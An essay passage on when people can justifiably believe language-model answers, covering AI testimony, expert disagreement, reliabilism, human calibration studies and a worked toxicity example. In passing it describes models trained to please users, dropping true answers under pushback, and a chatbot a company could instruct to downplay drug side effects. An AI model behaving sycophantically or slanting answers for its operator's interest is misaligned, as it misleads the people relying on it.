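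Freiman proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for beliefs that come from a non-human source but have content expressed in ordinary language. It would let philosophers assess both the sentence and the software behind it without treating the machine as a person. Iizuka objects that Freiman doesn't say when such a belief is justified. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, criticises Freiman's later term "AI-testimony" on similar grounds, and adds that its definition may exclude cases it should cover. Suppose a student generates several essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands one in. Her professor realises a model wrote it, but still learns something from it. Because the student chose the essay, it may not count as AI-testimony, which requires that no human be directly involved in producing it.

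Bell proposes reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, without claiming that it is one. He adapts three conditions from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. The system and the human must share observable features, those features must account for the property in question, and no known difference may break that connection. His main example is Amber Ross's work on opaque AI. She argues that since laypeople can be right to defer to experts whose reasoning they can't follow, they may sometimes be right to defer to AI systems whose workings nobody can explain.

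Bell's method works well for some features and badly for others. When two experts disagree, a layperson can look at their track records, their biases and whether other experts agree with them. Bell thinks these considerations carry over to AI systems. Track records clearly do, but agreement is riskier to rely on because leading models share so many mistakes. Human experts share mistakes too, but not necessarily to the same degree. A layperson could use Bell's third condition to account for this difference only if she already knew about it. Bell accepts that his method gives less direct help with questions about how a system's training affects whether we should believe it.

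We could instead judge AI systems as scientists judge their models. Meteorologists compare a weather simulation's forecasts with the weather and learn where it fails, without asking whether it is sincere. Freiman reports an argument by John Symons and Ramón Alvarado that when people rely on such a simulation, they are really trusting the experts who use it. He objects that a chatbot's users read its output directly, with no expert in between. Those users do lack an important safeguard, but that doesn't make it wrong to judge a chatbot by checking its output against the facts.

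A more serious difference is that a conventional weather simulation contains equations for how air moves, which give its builders some reason to trust it in weather they haven't seen. The developers of a language model didn't write in the chemistry of the liver, so the chemist has less theory to rely on and needs more evidence from tests. With that adjustment, this standard suits her best, because applying it means examining the model's errors on compounds like hers.

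### When nobody stands behind the answer

Whether a machine counts as an informant or an instrument matters most to someone who has no track record to consult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes asking a stranger for directions to a petrol station. We normally follow his directions even though we can't check his competence or honesty. It gives several reasons why this is sensible. Most testimony is true, and conversation depends on a norm of truthfulness. Liars risk their reputations, and most people were brought up to be honest and rarely gain by lying. Speakers also know that hearers will reject wildly implausible claims.

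Some of these reasons apply to a language model in a weaker form. A model has no reputation of its own, and its developer's reputation depends on millions of answers, so one mistake about an obscure compound will hardly affect it. Training may teach a model to be truthful, as upbringing may teach a person. A model doesn't lie to get out of trouble at work, but its training may have rewarded answers that please people.

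The hearer's sense of what is plausible still offers some protection. Iizuka calculates how much, using a model whose statements are true with probability a, and a user who correctly tells true statements from false ones with probability b. If she believes only the statements she judges true, the chance that one of them really is true is:

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If a is 60% and b is 90%, this comes to about 93%. But the calculation assumes that the user is good at spotting errors, and Iizuka says we don't yet know how good people are at this with AI systems. The chemist asked about her compound because she couldn't tell whether it was toxic. If her judgement is right only half the time, her filter leaves the figure at 60%.

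If no one has taken responsibility for a machine's answer, we lack the reason to believe it that the assurance view emphasises. One response is to look for a responsible person earlier in the process that produced the answer. Lackey describes a teacher who doesn't believe in evolution but teaches it accurately because her school requires it. Lackey thinks the pupils can gain knowledge from these lessons. A philosopher who thinks knowledge has to come from a speaker who has it could say the real testifier is the school board, which knows the lesson is true.

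This works less well for a language model. Nobody at the developer has approved the sentence about the chemist's compound the way the board approved the lesson on evolution. The people who wrote the training text can't vouch for the sentence either, since, as Freiman points out, they never intended to assert it. He also warns that treating a system's answers as the testimony of a group hides the responsibility of the people who built the system.

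Developers can still answer for the system as a whole. The maker of a thermometer states its range and margin of error, and buyers can complain if these are wrong, even though the maker doesn't vouch for each reading. A developer could likewise publish how often its model is wrong about liver toxicity and accept responsibility for that figure. Users can take responsibility too. If the chemist writes in a safety report that her compound is toxic, she has made her own assertion, and her readers can hold her to it wherever she got the idea.

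Other people can check a source's reliability on a listener's behalf. Goldberg argues that young children can gain knowledge from testimony partly because adults protect them from unreliable speakers. A hospital that tests an AI system before its doctors use it would protect them in a similar way. The doctors could then rely on it without studying its record themselves, but only for the uses that the hospital had tested.

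### Whether this makes the answers worse evidence

Accountability can make a speaker's answers better evidence by discouraging guesses. Suppose a toxicologist knows the answer for 60% of compounds and can only guess about the rest, with an even chance of being right. If he always answers, he calls 80% of toxic compounds and 20% of harmless ones toxic, so his answer of "toxic" has a likelihood ratio of 4. If concern for his reputation makes him say "I don't know" three-quarters of the times he would have guessed, those figures fall to 65% and 5%, and the ratio rises to 13.

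But a developer could achieve the same effect by penalising wrong answers in training. If a model knew as much as the toxicologist and declined to answer as often, its answer would have the same ratio of 13, even though nobody had vouched for it. Accountability can also make evidence worse. A toxicologist who fears being blamed for missing a danger may call too many compounds toxic, and a model rewarded for caution in training may do the same.

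The lack of an accountable speaker matters more when the error rates are unknown. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source either always tells the truth or guesses. Suppose the chemist's general knowledge of people makes her 90% sure that a toxicologist is reliable, but she is only 50% sure that a new language model is. Suppose also that either would say "toxic" half the time if it were guessing. An answer of "toxic" from the toxicologist has a likelihood ratio of 19 and raises the probability that the compound is toxic from 10% to 68%. The same answer from the language model raises it only to 25%. Before any checks, the language model's answer is therefore weaker evidence for her, even if the language model is actually more reliable than the toxicologist. A good track record on similar compounds would remove this disadvantage.

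Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that the problem is more basic than missing records. He claims that an informant deserves the kind of trust we place in people only if it presents what it believes to be true. In his view, generative AI can't do this because it doesn't understand its own output. Some philosophers dispute that, but even if he is right, we may still be able to learn from the output, as we do from thermometers.

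His second argument applies to instruments as well. He accepts that generative AI is generally reliable but argues that it isn't safe, meaning that its answers could easily have been wrong. Nobody should trust a parachute that comes close to failing on every jump, even if it opens 99% of the time. Similarly, someone who concludes from the long odds alone that her lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but she doesn't know it, because she would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. Pritchard concludes that merely trusting generative AI can't give us knowledge, but that using it and checking the results can.

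The lottery example also shows how AI answers can be strong evidence despite this conclusion. The long odds are an excellent reason to believe that the ticket has lost, even if they aren't enough for knowledge. Similarly, a "toxic" answer can be strong evidence for the chemist, whether or not trusting it could give her knowledge.

Probably not all of a model's answers are unsafe, either. Pritchard points out that models invent facts and usually withdraw them as soon as a user objects, which he takes as a sign that models are indifferent to the truth. But a sycophantic model will also withdraw a true answer, so the withdrawal doesn't show how the model arrived at that answer. The false beliefs that Slocum and colleagues trained into a model often survived several rounds of argument. Safety seems to vary with the question. GPT-4o's answers about toxicity were plainly fragile, since their accuracy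 depended so heavily on the prompt. An answer that stays the same under many wordings is less fragile, though it may still be wrong.

Pritchard is right that fragility matters for decisions. Suppose a toxicologist and a model are each wrong about 1% of compounds, but the toxicologist's mistakes all concern unusual molecules, while the model's are scattered among easy cases. A chemist can guard against the toxicologist's mistakes by testing the unusual molecules, but she can't tell which of the model's answers to test. Pritchard notes that skydivers carry a second parachute for this sort of reason. A backup helps only if it doesn't share the original's fault, so the chemist would do better to check a model's answer with a laboratory test than with another model trained on much the same text.

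A machine does have one advantage as a source, which is that people can check it more freely than they can check a person. A stranger who gives us directions will probably be offended if he sees us ask somebody else. Iizuka notes that users can put slight variations of a question to a model as often as they like, and share what they find with millions of others. Few toxicologists would agree to be quizzed on 300 compounds that somebody has already tested, but the chemist can do this with a model before she believes what it says about her own compound.

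## How a reader can tell which systems to trust

Many people who consult a language model have no tested compounds to quiz it on. Suppose the chemist asks two models whether her compound is toxic, and they disagree. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) studied the same problem with people. He asked how a novice who can't rely on an opinion of her own can justifiably choose between two experts who contradict each other.

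Goldman defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. He lists five kinds of evidence a novice might have about which expert is better: the arguments each one gives, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. All five apply to AI systems, but some are much weaker evidence about AI systems than about human experts.

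### Arguments and agreement

A novice can sometimes check an expert's argument herself by confirming its premises and seeing that they support the conclusion. Often she can't, because only an expert could tell whether the premises are true. She can still watch two experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other doesn't, Goldman takes this as some evidence that the first knows more.

This works with people because it is hard to answer objections without knowing the subject. Suppose an expert who is right answers every objection in 90% of debates, and one who is wrong does so in 30%. A full set of answers then favours the expert's conclusion by 3 to 1. But a language model can easily produce a plausible reply to almost anything. If the figures for a model were 98% and 94%, the ratio would be about 1.04 to 1, and the chemist would learn almost nothing from the debate. Even with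 people, Goldman warns against relying on quick, smooth replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too.

Checking the premises is still worthwhile. If a model's argument is that liver enzymes turn part of a chemist's molecule into a reactive product, she can look for that part in the structure and read the cited papers. She should ask for an argument whose steps she can verify, even if another would be more persuasive.

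Agreement among experts can also mislead. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence for his opinion, even though they are exactly as reliable as he is. A second source's agreement counts only if that source is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Two leading models may barely meet this condition, because they share so many errors.

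Goldman describes two ways a second source can add to the evidence from the first. It can reach its conclusion independently, for example by running its own experiment, or it can critically examine the first source's reasons and reject them if they are bad. A test on liver cells would give the chemist independent evidence. Asking another model to criticise the first one's argument could also help, but only if the second model catches mistakes that the first missed.

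### Credentials, interests and track records

A degree shows that established experts judged that its holder had mastered the basic methods and facts of a field. It also suggests other abilities, because someone who passes a toxicology exam has usually spent years in laboratories, where teachers corrected her mistakes. A model can pass the same exam without that experience, so its score is mainly evidence of how well it answers similar questions. But every copy of a model version has the same abilities, whereas a good expert's students may be better or worse than their teacher.

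Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs to show how interests can matter. Among studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have funded studies of more promising drugs, which would explain part of the difference. Even so, if 95% of company-funded studies reach no unfavourable conclusion, a reader learns little from the lack of one.

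The companies that train a model and sell access to it have interests that can bias its answers, even though the model itself has no salary to protect. Developers gain when users like the answers, and a drug company could instruct a chatbot on its website to play down side effects. The chemist can usually find out who runs a service, but not what instructions it gives the model. Goldman thinks a bias that a whole field shares is especially hard for novices to detect, because the experts will all agree. If most developers reward answers that people like, comparing their models won't reveal a shared tendency to please. The chemist can look for it by asking one model the same question in two separate conversations, once as someone who hopes the compound is toxic and once as someone who hopes it is safe.

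Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. He argues that novices can check them even when only experts can answer a field's questions, because an answer that is hard to know at one time can be easy to check later. Most people alive in 2000 could only guess whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works after a repair. Repeated success is especially convincing when a question has many possible answers, as when a doctor has to choose among thousands of medicines.

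Track records carry over to AI systems better than the other four kinds of evidence, though a record on checked questions is weaker evidence about hard or unusual ones. The chemist can quiz a model, whereas a juror, as Goldman points out, can't investigate the expert witnesses' records.

Goldman is cautious about how often all this will help. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, arguing that trying to settle such disagreements won't reliably lead a novice to a better-justified judgement. But the chemist can treat the disagreement between her two models as a reason to test the compound, rather than choose between them.

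### Trusting a system without seeing how it works

Scientists faced a similar problem with computer simulations, which take too many steps for anyone to check. Philosophers call such processes epistemically opaque. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that researchers can still be justified in believing a simulation's results. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. In an example they quote, a good espresso makes another good cup more likely if it came from a reliable machine, but not if a bad machine made it by luck.

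They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis looks for results that differently built models share. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and one of regional populations, agreed closely on when it would peak, although the regional one had 5% to 10% more of the population affected.
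- A history of successes and failures shows which techniques tend to work.
- Experts choose the assumptions and judge whether the results are plausible. On its own, this is weak evidence for most simulations.

Durán and Formanek also want reasons to think these methods are themselves reliable, and admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the view to machine learning and argues that accuracy isn't enough. His example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to classify about 1,850 ID photographs as showing criminals or non-criminals. It reached an AUC of 0.95. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests it had originally found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán objects that criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and that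 the network used no knowledge of these. He concludes that its output wouldn't justify calling anyone a criminal. Besides technical performance, he wants evidence that a system fits established science and that researchers have tested, replicated and debated its results.

Even if no one can explain it, an AUC of 0.95 may be strong evidence that the network will work on more photographs from the same sources. But the two sets might have differed in some way unrelated to crime, and the network would then fail on photographs from elsewhere. Scientific understanding helps us judge whether a system will continue to succeed outside the test.

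The main objection to computational reliabilism is that its signs of reliability certify a system only for uses that somebody has already tested. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) notes that systems are often less reliable in use than on carefully prepared test data. Durán himself gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It was successful in the United States, although reports suggest that IBM exaggerated many of its claims. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis.

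A change in the mix of questions alone can cause this. Suppose a model is right about 95% of marketed drugs and 70% of new compounds. It will score 92.5% on a test where 90% of the questions are about marketed drugs, but only 72.5% on the chemist's questions if 90% of them are about new compounds. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore proposes estimating reliability separately for each domain, using the mix of tasks that people bring to the model. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) adds that doctors and an AI system may rank differently depending on how broadly we define the task, so a rule to defer to the more reliable one may not tell us whom to believe.

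Defenders can reply that they never claimed a system could be certified as reliable for every use. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines a system's reliability relative to a task, and holds that this reliability gives people reasons that further evidence can overturn. Durán accepts that a system may be reliable in only one setting. He also treats reliability as a tendency to be right rather than a past score, so an explanation of why a system succeeds can support trusting it in new cases.

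This reply works better for simulations than for language models, which have less established theory behind them. A history of checks is evidence only where it predicts present errors or shows that a system stays stable when conditions change (*Grounding Without Corrective Control*, 2026).

Another objection is that reliability isn't enough to justify a belief, because a person should also be able to reflect on her grounds for it. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) defends this view. A chemist who has read a model's test results partly meets this requirement, because she has a reason to trust the model even if she can't follow how it reached its answer. Goldman makes the same point about novices, who may lack an expert's reasons but still have reasons to think those reasons are good.

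### How people judge AI answers

Most people don't consult test results before they believe an answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examines what they rely on instead. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with its explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which was calculated from its token probabilities and hidden from participants. They used AUC, a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, on which guessing would score 0.5.

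| Model and type of question | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| A small version of GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations conveyed little of it. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

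In the second experiment, the researchers gave 179 other people explanations of different lengths that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Expressions of doubt lowered people's confidence, with very strong evidence for the effect (Bayes factors above 100). A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio, here for the hypothesis that the wording has an effect. Longer explanations raised confidence, with a Bayes factor of 25 for long ones over short ones, but they didn't help people tell right answers from wrong. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and a phrase expressing how sure the model was.

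Steyvers and colleagues also looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's confidence. People's judgements of the model were better in these cases, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across these questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers were right 39% of the time. Knowing when to doubt a model is of limited use to someone who has no better source, but it is more useful to the chemist, who can send the doubtful compounds to a laboratory.

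These models are old, and the researchers chose questions spread across levels of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People may be less overconfident about a model that is usually right. But the effect of length is a reason for caution with any model that writes long, fluent explanations.

What people hear about AI also affects how they use it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) assigned 470 US adults to watch either no video or a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. People who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities, such as having intentions, to the models. A second study, with 604 people, found the same effect, and also found that the machine video made people less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers.

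Chen and colleagues review earlier research in which people were largely sensitive to whether a model's answers were consistent, but less sensitive to whether they were correct. They also report that explanations can increase people's reliance on models, while expressions of uncertainty can reduce it. People are therefore likely to place too much trust in a model that is consistently wrong and explains its answers well.

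### What developers and institutions could provide

If readers judge answers badly from the text alone, they need other information. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes standards for AI systems that pursue knowledge with little human supervision. The researchers, from Google, want such systems to show that they are competent, to be open to refutation, and to behave with intellectual virtue. The researchers also call for technical systems that record where information came from, and for "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's resilience.

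Provenance records would help the chemist tell whether several sources all trace back to one. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of published US news articles. If a model finds three web pages that call a compound safe, people may have written them from separate experiments, or another model may have written all three from memory. A provenance record can keep her from counting the same claim three times, though it can't show that the claim is true.

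A reader could ask the system for claims that a test could contradict. The claim that a substance "kills half of human liver cells within two days at a stated concentration" could turn out to be false, while "may affect the liver" fits almost any result. Testing many specific claims would show how often the model is right.

Audits could supply that record for people who can't produce it themselves. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* counts stress tests and public and expert debate among the signs of reliability, because they let outsiders challenge a system and get it corrected. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* distinguishes a system's accuracy from its capacity to correct errors. Auditors would have to measure that capacity separately, by counting how often the system fixes a mistake and how often it intervenes when nothing is wrong. Auditors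 also have interests, and those chosen and paid by the developer raise the same concern as the company-funded drug studies.

Error rates by topic would be the most useful disclosure for the chemist, but measuring them takes a lot of work. If a model flags 80 of 100 toxic compounds, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 72% to 88%. An auditor who wanted this precision for both toxic and harmless compounds would need 200 checked answers per topic, or 10,000 for 50 topics, and would have to repeat the work for each new version.

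### The verdict on the chemist's compound

The table lists what the chemist would have to know before she could give the model's answer its proper weight.

| What she needs to know | What is available today |
|---|---|
| How common liver toxicity is among compounds like hers | Her laboratory's past results, if it has tested enough similar compounds |
| How often this version of the model answers "toxic" for toxic and for harmless compounds | Published scores for some models on related tasks, but she should measure this model herself |
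| Whether the tested compounds resemble hers | A comparison of their structures, though the model may not treat similar structures alike |
| Whether the model recalled the test results | Usually a training cutoff but not the training text, so unpublished results are safest |
| Whether the answer survives rewording and repetition | She can check this now |
| Whether the answer states what the model believes | She can keep her own opinion out of the question, but lie detectors are still weak |
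| Whether its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones | She can get a rough idea from about 50 tested compounds |

She can make only a crude estimate from published figures alone. The open model that Ebner and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.703 on twelve toxicity assays. If her model were equally good at judging liver toxicity, and made both kinds of error at the same rate, it would correctly classify about two-thirds of toxic compounds and two-thirds of harmless ones. A "toxic" answer would then have a likelihood ratio of about 2 and raise the probability that her compound is toxic from 10% to about 18%.

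She can get a better estimate from unpublished results for similar compounds. Suppose a colleague has results for 60, of which 20 are toxic, and the model flags 14 of the toxic ones and 10 of the 40 harmless ones. The ratio for an answer of "toxic" is 0.70 / 0.25, or 2.8, which gives a 24% probability that the compound is toxic. Because the sample is small, the 95% range runs from about 14% to 36%. An answer of "not toxic" has a ratio of 0.30 / 0.75, or 0.4, and lowers the probability to about 4%, with a range from 2% to 8%.

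Suppose that discovering toxicity late would cost her 20 times as much as testing the compound now, and that the test would detect it. Testing is then worthwhile whenever the probability of toxicity is above 5%. If the model's answer is "toxic", she should test the compound but not abandon it, since it is still more likely to be harmless. If the answer is "not toxic", she should probably test it anyway, because the range extends above 5%.

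The model can still help her decide what to test first. If she had 100 such compounds, 10 of them toxic, the model would flag about 30. Testing those would find about 7 of the toxic ones, while testing 30 at random would find about 3. But if her compound is unlike any of the 60 she used to check the model, she has no measured ratio for it, and the model's answer should move her estimate only a little from 10%.
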